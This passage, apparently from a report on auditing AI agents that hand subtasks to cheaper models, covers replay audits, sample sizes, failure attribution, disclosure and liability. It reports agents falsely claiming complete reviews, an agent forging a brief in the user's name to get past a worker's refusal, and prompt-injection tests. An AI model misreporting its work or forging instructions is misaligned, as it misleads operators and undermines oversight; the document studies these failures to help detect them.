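There is much less evidence on how well judges rate delegated code, summaries or research. SwarmBench's judge agreed fairly well with a human annotator, but Arya and Jain didn't compare theirs with human raters. Before using a judge for such work, an operator should have people rate a sample of the same kind of subtask. Comparing their ratings with the judge's shows how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. The auditor needs this information to correct the judge's estimate for the rest of the work.

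## Designing an audit that can detect a loss of quality

Once the company knows which segments Haiku translated and has a way of scoring them, it might simply compare Haiku's error rate with Fable's. That comparison is misleading, because the lead agent chose which segments to hand off and picked the ones it thought were easy. These invented figures show what can go wrong:

| | Errors in easy segments | Errors in hard segments | Errors overall |
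|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's 800 segments | 6 of 300 (2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 56 of 800 (7%) |
| Haiku's 200 segments | 7 of 175 (4%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

Haiku made errors twice as often as Fable on both easy and hard segments, but its overall error rate was lower because most of its segments were easy. Given its error rates on easy and hard segments, Fable would have made about six errors in Haiku's 200 segments, so routing them to Haiku doubled the number of errors.

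This is selection bias. Comparing easy segments only with other easy ones would remove it here, but a real auditor has no labels showing which segments are hard. The bias can also make workers look worse than they are, as when an agent hands off whatever is long and tedious.

### Replaying the same brief

The remedy is to replay the task by running the same brief again on the other model. Both models translate the same segments, so any difference in difficulty disappears. The auditor restores the project files to their state when the original worker started, launches a new worker in the same harness version with Fable pinned, and gives it the original brief word for word. A judge then compares the two translations without knowing which model wrote which.

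The auditor has to choose the briefs before seeing how good the outputs were. A model's output varies from run to run, so if the company replayed only the segments Haiku got wrong, Fable would get some of them right by luck, and Haiku might too on a second attempt.

Arya and Jain made a similar blind comparison when they profiled their models, but each model did whole tasks alone. The cheap model's server code therefore had to work with the cheap model's own database, and a low score could partly reflect an earlier mistake. Replaying one brief avoids this because both models start from the same files. Two of their precautions are worth copying. On one application, they swapped the order in which the judge saw the two models' work, which changed the scores by an average of 0.21 points out of ten. They also told the judge to ignore speed and token use. The whole profile cost about $30 in model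 calls.

A replay also tests the brief. If the lead didn't mention that "Close" refers to a valve, Fable may choose the German word for "near" too, in which case the downgrade didn't cause the error.

Replay can't measure the effect on the finished manual, because the lead may correct a worker's mistake or copy it into its own segments. To measure that, the company would have to rerun the entire job with every worker forced onto Fable, at $60 per run.

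### How many outputs the audit needs

Suppose that Fable gets 5% of a certain type of segment wrong and Haiku gets 8% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who draws a separate sample for each model needs this many outputs from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 outputs per model.

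If the auditor doesn't know which model wrote what, they can only compare finished work from before and after the agent began delegating. Suppose the agent hands a random fifth of the segments to Haiku. The overall error rate then rises from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% = 5.6%. The difference to detect shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.6, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference, so the auditor needs about 21,900 outputs from each period. The best practical reason to record which model wrote each segment is that the auditor can then sample Haiku's work directly, which brings the requirement back down to 1,060 outputs per model.

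Replay reduces the number further if the two models tend to fail on the same segments. When both outputs are right or both are wrong, the pair contributes nothing to the difference, so only the segments on which exactly one model fails add noise:

briefs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of briefs on which exactly one model fails ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose both models fail on 4% of briefs, Haiku alone fails on another 4%, and Fable alone fails on another 1%. The error rates are still 8% and 5%, but the auditor needs only 7.85 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0009, or about 440 briefs. If the models' errors were unrelated, the auditor would again need about 1,060 briefs, though replay would still remove the selection bias.

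Even 440 segments is more than the pump manual can provide. If the company replayed all 200 of Haiku's segments, it could reliably detect only a rise of at least five or six percentage points in the error rate. To detect a smaller rise, it would have to pool segments from several manuals.

These figures also assume that errors occur independently. A worker that picks the wrong word for a valve will probably use it in every table it translates, so twenty segments from one worker give the auditor less information than twenty segments from different workers. With twenty segments per worker, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between segments from the same worker nearly doubles the sample required, since 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

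Rules of thumb tend to recommend too few test cases. UT Austin's *Optimize cost per accepted result*, a set of lecture slides, recommends testing at least 100 cases before routing a type of work to a cheaper model. If five of those 100 cases contain errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. A sample of that size can rule out a disastrous error rate, but it can't distinguish 5% from 8%.

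### A partial fault that routine tests missed

Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2025, which shows that a company with far more data than any operator can miss a fault in part of its traffic. This wasn't a downgrade in the sense used here, because the affected users were getting the model they had asked for.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September but didn't finish rolling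 out the fix on every platform until 18 September.

Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic as saying that its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The formula suggests that the fault may also have affected too few requests for the tests to detect. Anthropic didn't publish an error rate for the misrouted requests, but suppose the fault raised it from 5% to 20%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would have risen to only 5.12%, and a before-and-after comparison would have needed about 520,000 outputs from each period. With 16% affected, it would have needed about 1,600.

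The fault also affected some users more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The company-wide average did not reflect the experience of someone whose whole session went to the wrong server. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs. An operator should therefore take a complaint about one session seriously even when the averages look normal.

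Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, but an operator can read its own agent's transcripts. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on its live systems. Yet in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had lowered quality, each in a different part of the traffic, and the company's tests hadn't reproduced the problems at first. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. If that meant the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take two separate samples of about 2,900 tasks each.

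One user found signs of the decline without judging any outputs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Auditors can easily count such habits in stored transcripts. A change in these habits doesn't prove that quality fell, but it is a reason to start replaying briefs.

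### Running the audit

For the pump company, an audit of the segments Haiku translates over a year could go like this:

1. Define a defect before looking at any output, for instance an error that would make a technician do the wrong thing.
2. Divide the segments by type and by how much harm an error could do, then sample the dangerous ones more heavily.
3. Replay each sampled brief on Fable.
4. Have a judge from another developer mark defects in both outputs, without the models' names and in random order.
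5. Have a German-speaking engineer check a random subset of the same pairs, also blind.
6. Use the engineer's verdicts to correct the judge's error rates.
7. Report the difference between the models with an interval.

An auditor who samples dangerous segments more heavily has to weight the results afterwards. Suppose 200 of Haiku's 2,000 segments are warnings and control tables. The company checks all of those and 240 of the other 1,800, and finds defects in 12% of the first group and 5% of the second. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the segments gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.7%. Dividing the 36 defects by the 440 segments checked would give 8.2%, which is too high.

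An imperfect judge makes a real difference between models look smaller. If the judge catches 70% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, true defect rates of 5% and 8% appear as 8.25% and 10.2%. The gap shrinks from three points to about two, and an audit with separate samples needs about 3,450 outputs per model to detect it, instead of 1,060.

The correction in step 6 is called prediction-powered inference. It uses the judge's verdicts on everything and people's verdicts on a random subset:

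corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the subset − judge's rate on the subset)

Suppose the judge flags 11% of 2,000 segments, and the engineer checks a random 200 of them. The judge flagged 20 of the 200, but five were false alarms and it missed one defect, so the engineer finds 16. The judge's rate on this subset is 10% and the engineer's is 8%, so the corrected rate for all 2,000 segments is 11% + (8% − 10%) = 9%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 12%. The engineer's verdicts alone would give 8%, with a wider interval of about 4% to 12%.

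This helps only if the judge is fairly good. If it disagreed with the engineer on 18 of the 200 segments instead of six, the corrected interval would be wider than the one from the engineer's checks alone, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. The engineer also needs to check both models' outputs for each brief, because the judge may miss more of one model's errors than the other's, and a single correction for both would hide that difference.

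The interval in step 7 shows how precisely the audit has measured the loss. Suppose that in 440 replayed briefs, only Haiku fails on 18 and only Fable fails on four. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.2. The company can conclude that Haiku is worse on these segments, but not whether it is slightly or much worse.

### Watching for a change over time

An audit covers only one period, and the next release of the harness may change which model handles which subtasks. Repeating the test every week makes false alarms more likely overall. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, twenty weekly tests on fresh samples have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

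A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping one running score. The auditor checks outputs one at a time, adds points for a defect, subtracts a little for a good output, and never lets the score fall below zero. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the amounts are:

defect: add ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05) = 0.47

good output: subtract ln(0.95 ÷ 0.92) = 0.032

About fifteen good outputs cancel the effect of one defect on the score. At an error rate of 5% the score tends to fall back to zero, and at 8% it tends to climb. If the company investigates whenever the score reaches 4, it will get a false alarm roughly once every 8,000 outputs. It will take roughly 400 outputs to detect a real rise to 8%, which is nearly three weeks at 20 checked outputs a day. A lower threshold would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

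The company should keep a separate chart for each serving model and type of subtask. If one chart covered all the work and only a fifth of it got worse, the score would still fall on average at the overall defect rate of 5.6%, and the chart might not raise an alarm for a very long time. If an LLM judge identifies the defects, the engineer also has to keep checking a few outputs each week. Otherwise, an update to the judge could be mistaken for a change in the workers.

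### Tracing a bad result to a subtask

The auditor can usually use the transcripts to find which worker wrote a bad segment of a translated manual. The source of the error is harder to find in a program that crashes or a report with a wrong total, because many subtasks contributed to the result. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution".

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per failure. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

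Newer methods do better by tracing how information moved between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used which earlier results, flag suspicious steps, and judge whether correcting each one would have rescued the task. In one failure from Who&When, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and another agent overlooked an entry in it at step 16, so the result at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Over the whole benchmark, it found the right agent in up to 72.3% of cases and the exact step in up to 52.7%.

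Accuracy in tracing a failure to its source falls sharply on longer jobs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original mistake. The paper's own method, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, identified the responsible role in 51.1% of cases and the exact step in 24.1%. Always choosing the role most often at fault in each type of task would have identified the right role in 40.3%. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reported a method that found the exact step in 46.0% of one part of Who&When and 29.1% of the other. In *LongRCA Bench*'s tests on long failures, that method found the exact step in 2.8%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so length may not be the only cause.

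People also find it hard to identify the step that caused a failure. When two annotators independently labelled the same long failed run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Some failures probably don't have one obvious cause.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a successor built by inserting errors into agents' runs, and DeFA found the exact faulty step in up to 80.3% of a sample. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that in two of the benchmark's eight text-based systems, a simple word-counting classifier picked out the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time by reading each step's reasoning in isolation, without checking whether it contradicted an earlier step. In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on that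 system's labels learned to rely on this and lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Untrained judges lost at most nine points, so DeFA, which isn't trained on the labels, may not depend on that clue. Still, an operator should give more weight to results on failures that happened naturally.

An auditor can use these tools to shortlist suspect outputs, then test each one by replay, which means replacing it with a correct output and rerunning the rest of the job. If the job succeeds several times in a row with the replacement, and still fails with the original, the auditor has good evidence that the original output caused the failure.

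The lead is often to blame for a bad hand-off. *LongRCA Bench* counts the brief as the root cause if it already contains the decisive error and the worker follows it faithfully. If the pump company's lead wrote in the brief that "Close" means "near", a Haiku worker that followed the brief isn't at fault, even though the transcript shows that Haiku wrote the wrong word.

### When replay fails or costs too much

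A replay is only fair if the new worker starts under the same conditions as the old one. Web pages change, other people edit the files, and a worker that sent emails or altered a database can't safely do so again. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the project from the time of the job and an isolated environment to run it in. If the original conditions can't be restored, the auditor can replay the brief on both models under today's conditions. That still compares the models fairly, but it doesn't show what Fable would have done at the time.

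Small differences in software can hide a fault. One of the bugs behind the April 2026 complaints gradually erased Claude's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A replay that started each worker afresh would have missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. One of the 2025 bugs could appear or vanish depending on whether Anthropic had its debugging tools switched on.

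Random samples are also poor at finding rare, severe errors. If an auditor checks n outputs and finds no such errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. So 200 clean segments are compatible with a rate of 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 segments takes about 3,000 clean ones. The pump company should check every warning, pressure limit and valve instruction instead of sampling them, whichever model translated them. It can also plant a few known errors in the test material to see whether the judge and the engineer catch them.

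The token price leaves out the cost of all this checking. UT Austin's slides recommend adding up the cost of model calls, tools, queueing, human review and rework, then dividing by the number of results that pass the quality check. For the pump manual, the downgrade saves just under 6 cents per segment. If it raises the error rate by three percentage points, it loses money once an average error costs more than about $2. Five minutes of an engineer's time to correct a table probably costs more than that.

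The audit can easily cost more than the downgrade saves. Replaying 440 briefs on Fable costs about $26. If judging both outputs costs another $53 and an engineer spends $200 worth of time on a subset, the total is about $280, which is what the downgrade saves on 24 manuals. A company that translates hundreds of manuals a year should pay for the audit, since it will learn which segments Haiku can safely translate. A company with one manual should spend $12 to have Fable translate the 200 segments again, and use the engineer's time to check the valve instructions.

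## What agents disclose, and who answers for the result

An operator who can't justify an audit has to rely on what the agent reports. The pump company's agent reported that it had translated and checked the manual but didn't mention Haiku. In recent tests, agents often left out more basic facts, such as how much of the work they had done.

### How accurate agents' reports are

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents truthfully report how much of a job they did. The agent reviews a set of files, writes a one-page brief and explains what its review covered. The five jobs range from a security audit of 100 code files to a work plan based on 519 documents. A file counts as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its workers.

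Twelve models carried out 1,140 reviews, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file unopened. A judge model compared the report from each incomplete review with the list of unopened files. In 52.8% of these reports the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Together, 80.4% of the reports were misleading, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

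In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were true but misleading. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their readers knew about the gap.

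In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to use workers or forbade it:

| | Workers forbidden | Workers required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

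Delegation improved the work and made misleading reports less common overall, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to admit it, and admissions fell from 66 to 12. The drop in admissions came from the Claude models. The GPT models misled in nearly every incomplete review, whether or not they delegated.

A lead agent that sees only its workers' summaries may not know which files they skipped. The benchmark pools what the lead and its workers read, so when a report misleads the operator, the results don't show whether the lead concealed a gap or repeated a worker's false claim.

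These rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success, for instance by announcing a fix that didn't work. Users needed 4.3 further turns on average to deal with such a problem.

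Neither study measured whether agents name the model that did the work. Smyth and colleagues print excerpts from three reports in which Claude Fable 5 used workers. All three mention the workers, one as "six parallel line-by-line reviews", but none names the workers' model. Three hand-picked reports can't establish a rate, but they show that an agent can disclose that it delegated without naming the model it used, which the pump company needs to know.

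### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reproduces the reply, in which Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that it can relay those agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and promised to analyse such settings in future, but didn't report how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

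In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described the company's automated audit as having "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios". But the audit did find that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed less often than earlier models that it had completed tasks.

Information can also be distorted between the operator and a worker. In one of Anthropic's internal sessions, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review, and a worker refused without a direct order from the user. Fable then started another worker with a brief written in the user's name, which claimed the user had written the review. An automatic permission check blocked the attempt. Anthropic found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, an auditor who finds an instruction in a brief should check that the operator gave it.

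OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes a broader comparison, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks. That result doesn't show whether Astra's reports were more accurate.

### Checking a report against the evidence

A reviewer can catch a false claim more easily if each claim in a report links to the evidence for it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that runs alongside an agent and organises the record of its session into three layers:

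1. Trace records are the messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code extracts from the transcript.
2. Evidence nodes group closely related records, such as a command and its output. Each file, table or code change also gets a node.
3. Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.

Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, "produces" connects a step to the file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to its test, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim. A reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back.

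For the pump manual, the claim "translated and checked" would link to two translation steps, Fable's 800 segments and Haiku's 200, each linked to that model's check of its own work. The reviewer would see at once that a second model had worked on the manual and that neither model had checked the other's part.

The links are less reliable than the records beneath them because a language model builds the upper two layers and can match claims to the wrong evidence. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions but don't measure its accuracy or test whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

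*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a similar check, in which an agent compared 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets with the evidence supplied for each. The agent classified 67.6% correctly, against 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with contradictory, mixed or missing evidence, but it also flagged a third of the sound claims, which an operator would spend a lot of time reviewing.

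Yang and colleagues got better results on agents' work reports. Their detector gives GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim, then has it compare each report with the transcript. The detector scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points more than Astra scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

Which model a worker used is much easier to verify than most claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses ordinary code to compare exact claims with stored values, and sends only claims that need interpretation to a language model. The system rejects any claim whose cited source it can't retrieve. Code could compare "Haiku translated segment 412" with the log, but a model or a person would have to decide whether a quick reread counts as "checked". The log also has to contain the right details.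 *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) found that condensed records of agents' sessions failed as evidence when they left out who took each action, and recommends keeping the full transcripts as well.

### Whether the operator needs to know

Suppose every report were accurate. It still wouldn't follow that a report should name the model behind every subtask.

One position is that only the result matters. If the pump company receives a manual that meets the agreed standard, it has what it ordered. Cheap models do some work as well as expensive ones, and knowing which model was used may prejudice the buyer. When the trained orchestrator in *Uno-Orchestra* could see its workers' names, it spent five times as much for less than a point of extra accuracy, and people may make the same mistake. Notices naming the model also take time to read, and an agent can make thousands of model calls a day.

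The opposing position is that the choice of model can be material, meaning it would affect a reasonable buyer's decision. This is most plausible if the buyer paid for a particular model, or if errors are so hard to see that the buyer has to judge the work partly by who did it. Economists call the second kind of product a credence good, because the buyer can't easily judge its quality even after using it, as with a translation into a language the buyer can't read.

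The argument from payment depends on how the operator pays. The pump company pays by the token, so it paid Haiku's much lower price for Haiku's work. It got a weaker model than it had chosen, but nobody overcharged it. If a translation agency had sold the company a "Fable translation" at a fixed price, used Haiku for a fifth of it and kept the difference, the argument would be much stronger.

For a routine search, the first position works fairly well. Suppose a Haiku worker looks for every file that mentions a pressure limit. The lead can open each file it lists, so a false match does little harm, and a general notice that small models handle searches should be enough. A missed file is more dangerous, because nothing in the result points to it. If the operator is going to change the limit because the search found it nowhere else, the report should include the search method and the model used.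 Better still, the lead could repeat the search with an ordinary text-search tool.

Legal clauses are harder to judge by the result. If a Haiku worker drafts the clause that limits a supplier's liability and leaves out an exception, the clause can still read well and cause no trouble until a dispute years later. For most clauses, the only test available on delivery is a lawyer's reading. A lawyer should read the clauses whichever model drafted them, because Fable makes mistakes too. But a lawyer with an hour to review a sixty-page contract has to choose which clauses to read closely, and it helps to know which ones came from the weaker model.

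The American Bar Association took a similar position in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). US lawyers don't have to tell clients about every use of generative AI, but they should if a client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case.

The second position is therefore right about work whose errors are hard to see, and the first is right about much of the rest. The operator's instructions should settle the remaining cases. If an operator has chosen a model, the agent should disclose when it uses a different one, since an operator who doesn't care which model does the work can say so once.

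A change of model can also affect safety. In one security test, the testing company Gray Swan tried to make Fable 5.1 obey malicious instructions hidden in programming tasks. Anthropic reports that its safeguards rerouted 95% of the answered requests to the older Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded on 9.8% of the rerouted requests and on none of the 369 that Fable answered itself. The two groups of requests differed, so these rates don't fairly compare the models. But an operator who believed Fable had answered all of them would wrongly attribute the successful attacks to Fable.

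### Disputes over hidden switching

Secretly weakening a model's answers can damage trust even when it affects very few requests. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with a safeguard that could weaken its help with developing advanced language models without visibly switching to another model. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* accepts that this affected only 0.03% of queries, but argues that the greater harm is to all the users who now wonder whether an odd answer was sabotage. It says that visibly switching to a weaker model in ten times as many cases would have been much better. Anthropic later changed the safeguard to fall back to an Opus model, as its other safeguards do.

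OpenAI faced a much larger dispute after it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. An automatic router began choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and older models such as GPT-4o disappeared from the menu. Many users complained that the answers had become worse, but they couldn't tell whether the model or the router was at fault. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI soon gave paying users GPT-4o back and let them choose between fast and reasoning modes.

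In September, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Late that month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch, and the replacement was newer than GPT-4o, so this wasn't clearly a downgrade. But users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. The pump company has the same problem with an agent that names its workers' models only on request, and models don't reliably identify themselves.

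### What the translation trade does

Translation agencies routinely pass work to freelancers, so they dealt with this question long before AI agents existed. ISO 17100 (2015), the international standard for translation services, lets an agency subcontract but leaves it responsible for the whole job. It also requires a second qualified person to compare the translation with the source text. It excludes machine translation that a person then edits, which a separate standard, ISO 18587 (2017), covers and requires to be comparable to a human translation.

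The two standards combine both positions on disclosure. The client doesn't need the freelancer's name, because the agency is responsible for the result and a second person has checked it. But the client can find out whether the text began as machine translation, because a different standard applies to it. The pump manual meets neither standard, because no person translated, edited or checked it.

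By analogy, an agent could reasonably omit the names of its workers' models from the main report if an independent checker had compared every segment with the source. Without that check, a model's name is one of the few pieces of evidence the operator has about quality.

Agencies' contracts also commonly forbid freelancers from subcontracting work or using machine translation without permission. One reason is confidentiality, which matters for agents too. Fable and Haiku both belong to Anthropic, but some harnesses let a lead agent start workers on other companies' models. The operator's text would then go to a company the operator may never have approved.

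### Who is responsible for a mistake

An agent can't pay damages or be taken to court, so responsibility for its mistakes has to rest with people and companies. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) argues that at least one human party should be accountable for every direct harm an agent causes that would otherwise go uncompensated. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), the party that delegates has to divide up the task and also settle who has authority, who is responsible, and where the worker's role ends. A typical brief describes the task but includes little about these other points.

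In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. A pump company that blamed Haiku for a wrong valve instruction would probably be held responsible too.

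The operator is therefore the first to answer to its customers. It may then have a claim against someone else, depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The lead chose Haiku although the operator had set only Fable | The operator, by forcing one model, and the harness maker, by showing the choice clearly | The settings and the tool call |
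| The operator set a worker's model, but a bug made the setting ineffective | The harness maker | The settings, the tool call and the response |
| A reseller ran a cheaper model under Fable's name | The reseller | Test results and signed responses |
| The lead left the meaning of "Close" out of the brief | The operator, by putting it in the standing instructions, and the model's developer, through training | The conversation and the brief |
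| The final report claimed a check that never happened | The model's developer, through training, and the operator, by checking the claim | The report and the transcript |

In their standard terms, harness makers and model providers usually disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of outputs and cap their liability. The operator will therefore often bear the loss from a faulty output, even when someone else was in a better position to prevent it.

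The customer's share of responsibility depends on what it could have known. A technician who buys a pump can't be expected to compare the German manual with the English original. If the pump company had instead hired a translation agency that ran the agent, the agency would be the operator and the pump company its customer. The pump company would then be responsible for explaining its valve terms when asked, but it couldn't allow for a cheap model that nobody had told it about.

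### What the law requires

Neither EU law nor US consumer law specifically requires an agent to name the model behind each subtask. More general duties can still apply.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has detailed logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. These systems must record events automatically. Deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) must keep any logs they control for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. Most of these duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so operators in these fields should confirm which date applies.

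Translating a pump manual isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to the company. The Act's transparency rules don't help much either, because they are about whether AI produced something, not which model did. They cover things like chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

The EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to supply instructions in the language of the country where the machine will be used. A translated manual must carry the words "Translation of the original instructions". The manufacturer doesn't have to name the translator, but it remains responsible for the instructions whether a person, Fable or Haiku translated them.

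The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts instructions among the things that can make a product defective. If a technician injured by a pump sues and the manufacturer fails to hand over evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the pump was defective. The usual time limit for claims is ten years after the product went on sale, but Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that uses agents for safety instructions should set it to keep them longer.

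In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The Commission presumes that express claims are material. An agency that advertised "every page translated by Fable" but used Haiku for a fifth of them would therefore take a real legal risk. An agency that promised only "AI translation" would have a better defence, unless its customers had good reason to assume it used a stronger model.

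In 2024 the Commission applied these rules to DoNotPay, an AI service that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. That case was about claims made to customers. If an agent made a false report to its own operator, the operator would more likely have to rely on its contract with the harness maker or provider. Private parties can't sue under section 5, though many states have similar laws that allow them to.

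### A minimal disclosure record

A short record for each delegated subtask would meet most of these needs. For the 200 segments, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the pump manual |
|---|---|
| Subtask | Translate 200 segments from English into German; list of segment numbers attached |
| Delegated by | Lead agent on Claude Fable 5.2, from the main conversation |
| Model the operator set | Fable 5.2 for the session; nothing set for workers |
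| Model requested, and by whom | `haiku`, by the lead agent in the tool call |
| Model named in the response | Claude Haiku 5.5; identity not tested |
| Reason for the choice | Lead judged the segments routine; no past results for this kind of text |
| Context supplied | The brief and the segments; surrounding tables not included |
| Checks | Worker reread its own translations; no check by the lead or a person |
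| Known gaps | Short table cells, including "Close", translated without context |
| Cost | $0.15, compared with $12.00 on Fable |
| Evidence | Request IDs and the worker's transcript, with the date on which they will be deleted |
| Operator told | In the cover note, on delivery |
| Person responsible | The company's head of technical documentation |

The harness should record the models, cost and request IDs from its own logs, because agents' accounts of their own work are too unreliable. The lead agent has to supply its reason for choosing those models and any known gaps in the work, and the record should mark these entries as the agent's statements. The company names the person responsible for the result before the job starts. An auditor can later check the models, cost and request IDs against the logs.

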